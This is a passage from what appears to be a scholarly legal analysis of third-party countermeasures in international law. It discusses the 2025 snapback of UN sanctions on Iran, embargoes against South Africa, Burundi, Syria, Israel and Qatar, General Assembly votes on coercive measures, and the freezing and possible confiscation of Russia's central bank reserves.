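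A separate case suggests how the defence might fare. In 2016 Iran sued the United States over measures against its assets, including a February 2012 executive order that froze the property of the Iranian government and its central bank. The International Court of Justice (2023) held that the measures under that order were not necessary to protect essential security interests. The Court could examine the American judgment for itself because the 1955 treaty requires that a measure be "necessary", whereas GATT's exception covers what a party "considers necessary".

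In *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023), the International Court of Justice upheld, by ten votes to five, an American objection to jurisdiction over Iran's claims about its central bank, because the bank did not qualify as a "company" under the treaty. The court therefore did not decide whether the United States could freeze the bank's assets. The case has since moved to compensation for other Iranian companies. Iran's claim is due by 25 November 2026 and the American reply by 25 August 2027, according to Fakti's *UN court sets deadlines for Iran and US to submit submissions*.

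Leaving the treaty may have helped the United States more than any legal defence, because since October 2019 it has no longer owed Iran the freedom of commerce that the treaty guaranteed. New US trade restrictions are therefore more likely to be retorsion.

### The return of UN sanctions in 2025

Resolution 2231 contained an unusual procedure, known as snapback, to stop a permanent member from using its veto to protect Iran if the deal failed. A participant in the deal could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to continue the sanctions relief, which any permanent member could veto.

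The UN official DiCarlo (2025) reported in *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback* that France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. A draft resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with only four votes in favour. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September (the evening of 27 September in New York). The EU restored its own measures the next day, including the oil embargo and the central bank freeze.

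China and Russia dispute that France, Germany and the United Kingdom had standing to start the snapback procedure and that they followed it correctly. Along with Iran, they maintain that Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025 and that the UN sanctions ended with it. The three governments and most Council members reply that the snapback was valid and that only the provisions suspending the sanctions have lapsed, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

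When the United States attempted a snapback in August 2020, the European governments rejected it, saying that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the deal. Their position in 2025 was stronger, because they had never withdrawn. Russia and China could still argue that a party that has broken an agreement should not be able to enforce it, and the Europeans had kept some sanctions in 2023 that the deal required them to lift. But they had done so in response to Iran's breaches of the nuclear limits, and Resolution 2231 did not expressly require the notifying state to have fully complied with the deal.

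If the snapback was valid, every UN member must again apply the sanctions in the six resolutions, and those that refuse are breaching the Charter. If it was not, states that freeze Iranian assets because of those resolutions need another legal ground. The EU's additional sanctions need a separate legal ground in either case, because even the restored resolutions do not require an oil embargo or a freeze of the central bank's assets.

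The snapback does not by itself prove the breach of international law that a countermeasure requires. Governments widely regard the 2015 deal as a political commitment rather than a binding treaty, and a state cannot take countermeasures in response to a broken political commitment. It would have to rely on a breach of Iran's safeguards agreement, the NPT or the Security Council's resolutions.

### Enforcement with a divided Council

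The disagreement has prevented the Council from supervising the sanctions it restored. In April 2026, according to Security Council Report, China and Russia apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for a panel of experts. On 17 September they vetoed a proposal to renew the panel's mandate, which eleven members had supported. The experts would have monitored compliance, but the Council had never managed to appoint them, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

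The veto did not repeal the sanctions, but it pushed their supervision toward groups of states outside the UN. France's ambassador said that his country would study how to enforce the sanctions, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). One model is the team that several governments set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in 2024. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body for Iran, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a group can collect evidence but cannot add names to the UN list, so a state that wants to freeze the assets of an unlisted company has to act on its own authority.

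Meanwhile, the IAEA's Board found new breaches by Iran and declared it in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The law of countermeasures does not cover those strikes or the war that began in February 2026, because they involved force. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency and refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely because Russia and China opposed the report.

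Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran blames its non-compliance on the attacks and that its ambassador to the agency called safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". If access is truly impossible, that could excuse Iran from admitting inspectors to those sites, but it would hardly excuse refusing to report on its nuclear material. Iran also could not easily defend the suspension as a countermeasure against the attackers, because it owes its safeguards obligations to the IAEA, which did not attack it. The attacks also cannot explain a finding that the Board made the day before they began.

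Western governments have continued to enforce the restored sanctions, though not always together. In September the EU endorsed a new American sanctions campaign without joining it, according to Euronews' *US claims EU joined new Iran sanctions push* (2026). In November the G7 countries promised to keep applying the snapback, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026). Neither commitment required these governments to say whether they could take countermeasures. They could rely on the UN resolutions where those applied and describe their other sanctions as policy.

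That may become harder if Iran leaves the NPT, which members of its parliament were debating in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A withdrawing state must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events that have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iran would remain responsible for earlier breaches, but once its withdrawal took effect, other states could no longer use countermeasures to make it observe the treaty. If the snapback was valid, the Council's order to suspend enrichment would still bind Iran as a UN member.

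## African, Arab and Asian embargoes and the UN votes against them

The states that went beyond the Security Council's sanctions on Iran were Western. Supporters of third-party countermeasures also cite earlier measures as state practice, but most of the states that took them were Western too. Chuvakhin, a critic who draws on Third World approaches to international law, writes that such measures are used "exclusively by developed Western states against developing countries". If this were right, the practice could hardly be representative enough to create a customary rule.

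The targets have included the Soviet Union, and African, Arab and Asian governments have imposed embargoes over breaches that did not injure them, so the claim is wrong about both the targets and the states that take the measures. But those embargoes are evidence of a right to countermeasures only if they broke an obligation to the target and the governments believed that the law allowed this.

### Apartheid South Africa

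India took trade measures against South Africa in 1946, after a new South African law segregated residents of Indian origin. Katselli Proukaki could not establish whether the measures broke any obligation. India also accused South Africa of repudiating an agreement between the two countries, so India could have claimed to be an injured state.

The African measures are better evidence. In the summer of 1960 a conference of independent African states in Addis Ababa called on states to embargo trade with South Africa, close their ports to its ships and refuse its aircraft landing and overflight rights. A month later Ghana banned all South African products, closed its ports and airports, and turned away South African visitors who would not declare their opposition to apartheid. Nigeria, Uganda, Indonesia, Kuwait and others also imposed embargoes. (Katselli Proukaki dates these to 1960, but some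 must be later, since Uganda became independent only in 1962.) In 1963 the Organization of African Unity (OAU) recommended similar measures to all its members. Cameroon, Ivory Coast, Libya and Sudan closed their ports and airports to both South Africa and Portugal, which still held African colonies.

Many of these states belonged to GATT, as did South Africa, and none invoked a GATT exception to defend its trade ban. The port and airspace closures are weaker evidence of countermeasures, because states may generally close their ports to foreign merchant ships and Katselli Proukaki names no air treaty that an African state broke. The only states Dawidowicz lists as suspending air agreements with South Africa are Australia and the United States.

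Katselli Proukaki sees the Addis Ababa decision as proof that African states believed they could break treaties to protect human rights. That is a lot to infer from a call for action against "shameful" policies. The UN General Assembly's reaction is better evidence because it included governments that had imposed no measures themselves. In 1962 the Assembly found South Africa in serious violation of international law and recommended a trade embargo. Arab states decided on a total oil embargo against the country in 1973. In 1980, 123 states, including GATT members such as Egypt, Pakistan and Sweden, voted for a resolution that commended the governments that had cut off oil without a Security Council order and urged others to do the same. An Assembly recommendation cannot release a state from a treaty, but the vote suggests that most governments then considered such embargoes acceptable, at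 least against apartheid.

Nigeria also nationalised the assets of British Petroleum, which supplied South Africa with oil, and the UN's Special Committee against Apartheid commended Nigeria for it. The nationalisation could not be a countermeasure against South Africa, because the company was British. If it broke an obligation to Britain, South Africa's apartheid policy did not excuse the breach.

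### Burundi and Syria

In July 1996 the army officer Pierre Buyoya seized power in Burundi, where civil war had followed the assassination of its first democratically elected president. Within days, neighbouring governments met in Arusha, Tanzania, and agreed on a trade embargo to restore democratic rule. Burundi is landlocked, so its neighbours could harm it more than most distant powers could.

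According to Katselli Proukaki, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda broke their GATT obligations to Burundi and did not invoke the security exception. Rwanda and Zaire also belonged with Burundi to a regional economic community whose founding treaty required three years' notice of withdrawal, and they may have broken that treaty as well. Burundi protested that the embargo violated the UN Charter, the OAU's charter and general international law.

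The embargo is thus hard to explain as retorsion, but it is less clear which breach it was responding to. In 1996 states did not clearly owe each other a duty to preserve democratic government. Massacres in the civil war violated obligations *erga omnes*, but the embargo's stated aim was to reverse the effects of the coup. A month later the Security Council expressed support for the regional leaders' efforts but did not order sanctions, so its support could not excuse a breach of GATT either.

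In November 2011 the Arab League suspended Syria over the killing of protesters, and later that month agreed on an asset freeze, a flight ban and a partial trade embargo. Dawidowicz connects the flight ban with an agreement that liberalised air transport among Arab states. The freeze of central bank assets raised the question of immunity. Members applied the measures unevenly, and Iraq and Lebanon refused to take part.

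The League wanted Syria to stop the violence and admit observers, which is the kind of aim a countermeasure must have. But it did not publicly argue that Syria's breach released members from their obligations. One could argue instead that Syria accepted collective discipline by joining the League. This argument is weak, because the League's charter provides for expelling a member but not for asset freezes or flight bans.

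### Israel since 2023

In December 2023 Malaysia barred Israeli-flagged ships from its ports and stopped ships bound for Israel from loading cargo there, citing "the ongoing massacre and brutality against Palestinians". The port ban was probably retorsion. The loading ban is harder to classify because Malaysia and Israel both belong to the WTO, which restricts export bans.

Türkiye suspended all trade with Israel in May 2024 and said it would resume trade only when Israel let enough aid into Gaza. The two countries had a free trade agreement, and Israel's foreign minister accused Türkiye of ignoring it. Colombia, which also had a free trade agreement with Israel, banned coal exports to Israel in August 2024 until Israel complied with the ICJ's interim orders in the genocide case brought by South Africa.

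The Turkish and Colombian bans probably broke trade commitments, unless a security exception covered them. Both governments also said what conduct would end the bans, so these measures resemble countermeasures more closely than many Western sanctions do. But neither government appears to have claimed that a non-injured state may suspend its treaties with a violator.

They may not have needed to make that claim for all the trade they stopped. In July 2024 the ICJ advised that states must not help maintain Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied Palestinian territory, and must take steps to prevent trade that does so. A government that stops trade with Israeli settlements can therefore say it is performing a duty. That duty would not justify a complete embargo, because much of Israel's trade has no connection with the occupation.

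### Why the embargo on Qatar is different

In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut relations with Qatar and closed their airspace and ports to it. They accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and breaking agreements it had made with its Gulf neighbours in 2013 and 2014. Qatar complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that the airspace closures violated aviation treaties. The four governments answered that the closures were countermeasures. In a related WTO dispute over intellectual property, Saudi Arabia relied on a security exception.

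The four governments defended their measures as ordinary countermeasures by states that Qatar had injured. They did not claim to be enforcing an obligation owed to everyone, although they might have argued that support for terrorism breached one. In 2020 the ICJ confirmed only that the aviation agency could hear Qatar's complaint, and the parties ended the dispute in January 2021 without a ruling on the defence.

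The embargo is therefore not a precedent for third-party countermeasures, but it weakens Dawidowicz's explanation that governments avoid the term "countermeasures" because coercion is diplomatically sensitive. These four governments used the term readily once they faced a legal claim, and they chose the version of the argument that the law clearly recognises.

### What the General Assembly condemns

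The General Assembly regularly criticises "unilateral coercive measures", its term for sanctions without Security Council authority. Three recent votes show how far governments disagree:

| Resolution | Date of vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures | June 2025 | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| Unilateral economic measures against developing countries | December 2025 | 127 | 14 | 38 |
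| United States embargo on Cuba | October 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

Iraq sponsored the second text on behalf of China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, according to the United Nations' record of the committee stage. Most supporters of these resolutions are developing countries. Albania, Australia, Austria and Belgium were among those that opposed the International Day, according to the UN General Assembly's *International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025). Far fewer states voted against the second text, which suggests that many Western governments abstained on it.

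Some governments that have imposed embargoes also support the campaign against them. Bahrain voted for the International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures eight years after it joined the embargo on Qatar. In October 2026 Egypt, another participant in that embargo, joined China, Russia, Iran and 24 other states in demanding an immediate end to all such measures, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026). Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained on the International Day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*.

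The resolutions probably do not address countermeasures at all. In December 2025 the Assembly urged states to eliminate economic measures that UN organs have not authorised "or that are inconsistent with" international law or the Charter, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. Read literally, the first half of that wording covers every sanction without UN approval, including retorsion and countermeasures by injured states. Both are lawful, so the wording can hardly be a statement of existing law. The 28 governments use equally broad language in their statement and even complain about tariffs. In 1986 the ICJ declined to treat American economic pressure on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary ban on intervention.

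The second half of the phrase is narrower but circular, because if third-party countermeasures are lawful, they are consistent with international law, so the Assembly has not condemned them.

One can also argue that a true countermeasure is not coercion in the Assembly's sense. In its 1970 declaration on friendly relations, the Assembly objected to economic pressure that makes a state give up the exercise of its sovereign rights. No state has a sovereign right to commit genocide or apartheid, so pressure to end them does not make the target give up any such right. This would explain how the Assembly could urge an oil embargo on South Africa in 1980 and later condemn unilateral measures. But the argument holds only if the target committed the breach, which targets often deny.

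Western states' explanations of their votes give little support to third-party countermeasures. In 2021 the United States defended sanctions as part of a state's sovereign right to determine its economic relations, but that is a description of retorsion. In 2003 the EU abstained on the resolution on economic measures and said that sanctions should respect WTO rules and the sanctioning state's contractual obligations. Taken literally, this would rule out countermeasures that breach a treaty.

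The resolution on Cuba is even weaker evidence about countermeasures. In it, the Assembly objects in particular to the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, an American law that affects companies in other countries. The resolution passed in 2024 by 187 votes to two with one abstention, according to the United Nations, so European governments that regularly impose sanctions must have voted for it. Support then fell to 165 votes in 2025 and 130 in 2026, the lowest in two decades, according to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026). In the past, support has followed relations between Washington and Havana, peaking at 191 votes in 2015 and 2017, so the recent fall does not necessarily mean that governments have changed their view of the law.

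The votes make it hard to argue that most states have silently accepted third-party countermeasures, though they do not prove that such measures are unlawful. Well over a hundred governments keep objecting to sanctions outside the UN, and their objections are broad enough to include countermeasures without singling them out.

### The objection from abuse

Many of these votes reflect a fear that governments had already voiced in 2000, that powerful states would use third-party countermeasures against weak ones. A state can hurt another by withdrawing trade only if the other depends on its market, banks or territory. Burundi's neighbours had that power over Burundi, but no comparable group could do the same to the United States or China. Even if all states had an equal right to take countermeasures, the stronger ones would in practice decide which violations have consequences.

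Non-injured states are often inconsistent in choosing whom to act against. The governments that most often impose sanctions have largely refrained from sanctioning Israel, while Malaysia, which has reportedly said that it does not recognise unilateral sanctions, closed its ports to Israeli ships. This inconsistency is not itself unlawful, since an injured state may also respond to one breach and overlook another. But a non-injured state relies on an interest common to all states, so it has more difficulty explaining why it enforces that interest only against its rivals. Selective enforcement also makes the practice less consistent and therefore weaker evidence of customary law.

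A state that imposes an embargo decides for itself whether the accusation behind it is true. Qatar denied supporting terrorism, and no tribunal examined the charge before its neighbours closed their airspace.

Proportionality is supposed to limit the harm when many states act on the same accusation, but the ILC wrote Article 51 with a single injured state in mind. Suppose a breach justifies countermeasures that cost the target $100 million a year, and ten states each take measures that cost it $30 million a year. Each state is well within the limit, but the target loses $300 million a year. If a court added the measures together, it would still have to decide which states had acted unlawfully. It could blame only the fourth state and those that came after it, which would reward the states that acted first. Or it could blame all ten, in which case a lawful measure might become unlawful because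 another government later took its own.

Real breaches have no such price, and almost any peaceful measure can seem proportionate to genocide. In the worst cases, the ban on countermeasures that violate fundamental human rights may therefore protect the population better than proportionality does. Retorsion is a further difficulty because it need not be proportionate. Thirty governments could keep their countermeasures within a joint limit and still ruin the target's economy by lawfully refusing to trade with it.

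### What safeguards could prevent

The ILC's debates and governments' comments in 2000 produced several proposals for limiting abuse. None is clearly established as a condition of third-party countermeasures.

The most widely discussed requirement is Crawford's, that the breach be gross and well-attested. It would probably rule out countermeasures over a coup without mass violence. If "well-attested" meant confirmed by a court, a UN inquiry or an international inspectorate, it would also rule out countermeasures based only on the accuser's word. It would not prevent selectivity, because states could still respond to one government's violations and ignore equally grave and well-documented violations by others.

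A duty to consult before acting would make governments explain themselves and let the target and its neighbours object. The Arab League, for example, gave Syria several deadlines before agreeing on sanctions. But a group of allies could satisfy the requirement by consulting only each other. Urgent asset freezes would need the exception that injured states already have.

Joint proportionality would address the accumulation of measures directly, but someone has to add up the effects and be able to tell a government to stop. Burundi's neighbours came fairly close to this when they set up a committee to coordinate their embargo, relaxed it in 1997 to let in more humanitarian goods and suspended it in January 1999. Such coordination is feasible for a handful of neighbours that decided on the embargo together, but much harder for thirty states that act under their own laws and have different interests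 in the outcome. The draft Article 54 of 2000 required states to cooperate but gave nobody the power to settle a disagreement.

Giving the Security Council priority would prevent individual states from undermining a response it had chosen. The effect depends on when that priority begins. Greece suggested in 2000 that states should not act alone once the Council was dealing with the matter. But the Council can keep a conflict on its agenda for years without acting, so a permanent member could protect an ally by vetoing every proposal. If states had to give way only once the Council had imposed measures, a veto would no longer block them. They would, however, be acting without the Council's supervision in the cases where the major powers are most divided and the risk of abuse is probably greatest.

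## The freezing of Russia's central bank reserves

On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion. Governments that wanted to respond had to act on their own authority. On 28 February they froze the reserves that Russia's central bank kept in their countries, which were foreign currency and bonds it could have used to pay for imports or support the rouble. The freeze involved far more money than any earlier one.

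Kamminga (2023) names Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as holders of Russian reserves. Most of the money, however, is in Belgium at Euroclear, a depository that keeps securities for banks and governments. The EU and the G7 countries froze about €300 billion in total, according to Kommersant's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд по иску ЦБ* (2026). Ukrinform's *European Council conclusions on Ukraine* gives €210 billion for the EU alone. Russia still owns these assets but cannot sell or move them.

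### Loans instead of confiscation

As Russia's bonds matured, cash built up at Euroclear and earned interest. In May 2024 the EU decided to spend the profits on Ukraine, mainly on military aid. In June the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, and in October the EU set up a mechanism that passes the income, but not the reserves themselves, to Ukraine so that it can repay the loans.

The EU's freeze depended on sanctions that member states had to renew unanimously every six months. A single government could therefore have vetoed the renewal and forced the return of the assets to Russia, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. To remove this risk, the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) on 12 December 2025, which prohibits transfers of the reserves indefinitely. The regulation is based on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning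 of the European Union, an emergency clause for economic difficulties that allows decisions by majority vote.

A week later EU leaders discussed a "reparations loan", under which the EU would borrow the cash held at Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025) reports that the plan was unworkable for the time being, mainly because Belgium resisted it. The leaders instead agreed that the EU would borrow €90 billion on the capital markets and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027, at no cost to the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia. Ukraine must repay this loan only once it receives reparations. Until then the assets stay frozen, and the European Council reserved the right to use them to repay the loan "in full accordance with EU and international law".

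The idea of using the assets resurfaced in August 2026 (Euronews, *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets*, 2026) but made little progress. In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that bringing the assets into the talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026). The European Commission proposed another €45 billion loan instead. Leaders failed to agree on it on 27 November, although 24 of the 27 governments supported it, and they planned to return to it in mid-December. Slovakia's prime minister, one of the opponents, argues that Russia will never pay the reparations on which repayment depends (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

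### The lawsuits of 2026

Russia's central bank has sued in Moscow and in Luxembourg. On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the bank about €200 billion in damages. Two higher courts upheld the award, the second on 22 October. Teraz.sk's *Rusky súd zamietol odvolanie Euroclear v prípade zmrazených aktív* (2026) calls the ruling rather symbolic because Russian courts have no jurisdiction in the EU. Euroclear nevertheless went to court in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026).

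In July an EU regulation restricted the recognition of such Russian judgments. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) that the central bank challenged the regulation on 15 September and called it an attempt to interfere in the Belgian proceedings.

The more important case is T-150/26, in which the central bank asks the EU's General Court to annul the December 2025 regulation. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reported the case in March. The central bank argues that the regulation violates its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity of states and their central banks, and that the EU needed a unanimous vote to adopt it. Twelve member states, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief have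 joined the case against the central bank, according to RAPSI's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026).

If the judges agree that the EU needed unanimity to adopt the regulation, they can annul it on that ground alone, without ruling on immunity. This view has supporters outside Russia. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the regulation mainly serves foreign policy and that adopting it by majority vote therefore violated the EU treaties.

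EU courts have also tended to avoid the international law of countermeasures. In *Rosneft* (2017), the European Court of Justice upheld earlier sanctions on Russia under the security exception in the EU-Russia partnership agreement. In Venezuela's later case, the General Court treated sanctions as an autonomous part of EU foreign policy. In September 2026 it dismissed Hungary's challenge to aid financed from the Russian assets because it has no jurisdiction over foreign policy decisions, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026).

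### Does immunity bind governments or only courts?

State immunity prevents one state's courts from judging another state, and it separately protects a foreign state's property from seizure. Central bank reserves are especially well protected. But governments and the EU froze Russia's reserves without going to court, so the freeze did not violate immunity if immunity restricts only courts.

The lawyers Tom Ruys and Ingrid Brunk (who has also published as Wuerth) take this view. A 2004 UN convention on state immunity supports it, since the convention's rules on seizing property cover measures taken in connection with court proceedings. Few states have joined the convention, so the answer has to come from customary law. The starting point in customary law also favours a narrow immunity, because a state normally has authority over property on its territory. In the *Asylum* case (1950), the ICJ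 refused to recognise exceptions to territorial sovereignty unless their legal basis was established in each case.

Kamminga finds it incongruous that a state could invoke its central bank's immunity against a foreign country's judges but not that country's government. This is a good objection because a minister can freeze an account by decree without hearing the owner. Janig examined what states have said about such measures and concluded that immunity protects state property against executive and legislative acts.

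As with the votes on unilateral coercive measures, the states that object to freezes are seldom the ones that impose them, which weakens the evidence for Janig's view. The United States, the EU and Japan, among others, have frozen foreign central bank assets since at least 1990, and it is hard to establish a rule as custom when most major holders of foreign reserves disregard it. But these states rarely say that immunity does not bind governments, so their practice is not clear evidence for Ruys and Brunk either.

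Some lawyers take a middle position and argue that immunity also applies when a government or parliament acts as a court would. On this view, a temporary freeze would be permissible, but a decree that took a state's money to settle a claim against it would violate immunity just as a court order would. This seems the most sensible reading, because otherwise a government could evade immunity by bypassing its courts.

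The ICJ may clarify the point in *Iran v. Canada*, which Iran brought in 2023. Iran complains of legislative, executive and judicial measures that Canada has taken against it and its property since 2012. A finding that executive measures alone had violated immunity would seriously weaken Ruys and Brunk's position. But the Court could decide the case on the measures taken by Canadian courts and leave the question open.

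Franchini, a scholar of central bank sanctions, thinks such sanctions probably violate several obligations besides immunity, including the ban on intervention and economic treaties. Security exceptions may cover some of these breaches. If they cover all of them and immunity binds only courts, the freeze was retorsion, and supporters of third-party countermeasures could not cite it as a precedent despite its size.

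### The freeze as a countermeasure

If the freeze did break an obligation to Russia, the argument for excusing it is stronger than in most of the earlier cases. The ban on aggression is owed to all states, and in March 2022, 141 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that deplored Russia's aggression as a breach of the UN Charter. Ukraine is an injured state and has asked others to put pressure on Russia, so the freeze would probably have fallen under both permissions in the ILC's draft of 2000. The lack of advance notice is no obstacle, because Russia could have moved the money if warned.

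Kamminga accepts the freeze as a third-party countermeasure to stop a serious case of aggression. Others are practically certain that it is a lawful countermeasure, though they find the question of immunity finely balanced. That confidence seems excessive for a freeze by states other than Ukraine. The freeze meets the conditions that a right to third-party countermeasures would presumably have, but this does not show that customary law contains such a right.

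States cannot rely on the gravity of Russia's conduct, instead of the law of countermeasures, to justify freezing its reserves. In 2012, in a dispute between Germany and Italy over Nazi crimes, the ICJ held that a state does not lose its immunity because it is accused of serious violations of international law. If immunity protected the reserves before the 2022 invasion, it still protected them afterward, and the states that froze them needed a legal justification for doing so.

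The regulation of December 2025 has complicated the EU's defence. According to its title, it addresses "the serious economic difficulties caused by Russia's actions", but protecting the EU's economy is not a proper aim for a countermeasure. The wording probably reflects the requirements of Article 122 rather than a considered position on international law. A few days later, EU leaders tied the continued freeze to reparations, which are a proper aim. The critics' claim that the regulation really serves foreign policy would therefore hurt the regulation in the General Court but help the EU defend it as a countermeasure.

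### What governments said

The G7 did not describe the freeze as a countermeasure, as Kamminga acknowledges. When the EU decided in 2024 to spend the profits from the frozen reserves, it stated only that this was consistent with its contractual obligations and applicable law. A government could say the same whether it regarded its conduct as retorsion or as a countermeasure.

The United States has suggested that it is an injured state, because it is one of the allies that "bankrolled" Ukraine's economy and military during the war. If this is correct, it can take ordinary countermeasures and does not need to rely on any right of non-injured states.

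The argument is doubtful because Article 42 requires the breach to "specially affect" a state, and the United States chose to bear the costs of helping Ukraine. If voluntary aid to a victim were enough, any state could make itself injured by sending aid, and little would remain of the distinction between injured and non-injured states. Still, the American position suggests that the United States saw a risk in relying on third-party countermeasures and looked for a safer legal basis, much as Qatar's neighbours did in 2017.

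The Netherlands, by contrast, has accepted that it may take third-party countermeasures in response to serious breaches. Its Advisory Committee on Questions of International Law, which advises the government and parliament, recommended this position, and the government endorsed it in April 2024. The government's view has changed since the ILC finished its work. In 2000 it had called the draft of Article 54 innovative, and it later regarded the law as unsettled.

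The Dutch government, which imposes sanctions, said publicly that the law allows non-injured states to take countermeasures. Evidence of this kind is missing for most of the flight bans and embargoes. However, the statement is the opinion of one state, and a general endorsement does not establish that the Dutch government thought the 2022 freeze needed to be excused as a countermeasure. Most other recent statements supporting such countermeasures concern cyber operations.

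Non-Western governments that condemned the invasion did not necessarily approve of the response. Only a minority of the 141 states imposed sanctions. Later in 2022, Bangladesh told the General Assembly that sanctions and countermeasures could do no nation any good and that the parties should resolve the dispute through dialogue. This policy objection does not show whether Bangladesh considered the measures unlawful.

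### Would confiscation be reversible?

States that freeze reserves can release them once Russia has complied. Confiscation would transfer ownership, usually so that Ukraine could spend the money, and it is difficult to reconcile with the duty to choose reversible countermeasures. The uses of the Russian assets that governments have adopted or considered raise this problem to very different degrees:

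| Measure | Does it break an obligation to Russia? | Can states reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the reserves | Disputed, mainly over whether immunity binds governments | Yes, by releasing them |
| Spending the interest | Probably only if the interest belongs to Russia | Only by paying Russia the same sum |
| Reparations loan | Disputed, since Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear | Yes, if the EU can refund Euroclear |
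| Confiscation | Very probably | Only by paying the money back |

The EU maintains that the interest is a windfall belonging to Euroclear, not Russian property. If that is right, the 2024 loans take nothing from Russia, and nobody needs to decide whether spending the interest is reversible. Philippa Webb, an international lawyer who has studied the options for confiscation, considers it unclear whether the arrangement is lawful, because that depends on who owns the interest.

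*Make Russia Pay* (2024), an advocacy paper, supports confiscation and cites a legal memorandum by Dapo Akande and other lawyers on countermeasures to compensate the states that Russia has injured. Supporters could also argue that countermeasures need to be reversible only "as far as possible". But the freeze already in place is reversible, so a government could hardly say that it had no alternative to confiscation.

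Another answer is that money is replaceable. If Russia later complied, states could pay it an equivalent sum, which would leave it in the same position as if they had returned the original bonds. This argument works only if the states undertake to pay, since any taking can in theory be undone by later payment. Such an undertaking would make the measure a forced loan, which was roughly the idea behind the reparations loan.

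The most persuasive answer relies on the reparations Russia owes for the damage it has caused, which will probably exceed the frozen reserves. If states credited the confiscated money against that debt, Russia would lose the assets but owe that much less, and states would have nothing to return.

No court has determined how much reparation Russia owes Ukraine, so states that confiscated the reserves to pay it would be collecting a debt before anyone had fixed its amount. They also cannot simply cancel Russia's obligation against their own, because Russia owes reparation to Ukraine, while Belgium and the other states holding the reserves owe Russia respect for its immunity. A countermeasure may put pressure on a state to pay its debt, which is different from taking the payment. Once Ukraine had spent the money, Russia could not get it back by ending the war, and confiscation would no longer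 give it a reason to comply.

Confiscation must also meet the other conditions for countermeasures. Critics argue that it would be disproportionate and that its wider effects might harm fundamental human rights. The proportionality objection is fairly weak if it concerns only the amount of money, given the scale of the destruction in Ukraine. The lack of reversibility is a more serious problem.

Kamminga does not think confiscation can be defended as a countermeasure, but suggests that states may be allowed to use it as a "lawful measure" to make good the damage. The phrase comes from Article 54, which refers to measures to ensure "reparation in the interest of the injured State". But Article 54 only preserves rights that exist elsewhere, so Kamminga needs a separate customary rule that permits confiscation. As evidence, he cites recent changes to Canadian law that allow the government to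 confiscate a foreign state's property over a grave breach of international law. In April 2024 the US Congress also authorised the president to confiscate Russian state assets. Two national laws are weak evidence of a customary rule, and an unused power to confiscate shows little about what other states accept.

Kamminga also warns of abuse, citing Afghanistan. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's assets and set aside half for possible claims by American victims of terrorism. Afghans, who had not chosen their rulers, stood to lose that money to citizens of the state that had frozen it. Brunk, writing as Wuerth (2023) in *Central Bank Immunity Sanctions and Sovereign Wealth Funds*, argued that the litigation over the Afghan assets and some of the proposals to confiscate Russia's reserves were contrary to immunity and could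 not be characterised as countermeasures.

### What the reluctance to confiscate proves

Governments have not confiscated the reserves, although they very much want the money for Ukraine and it is within their reach. Brunk also infers from this that the law on central bank immunity and countermeasures does not allow them to take it. On this view, the absence of any third-party countermeasure that overrides central bank immunity suggests that customary law does not permit such measures.

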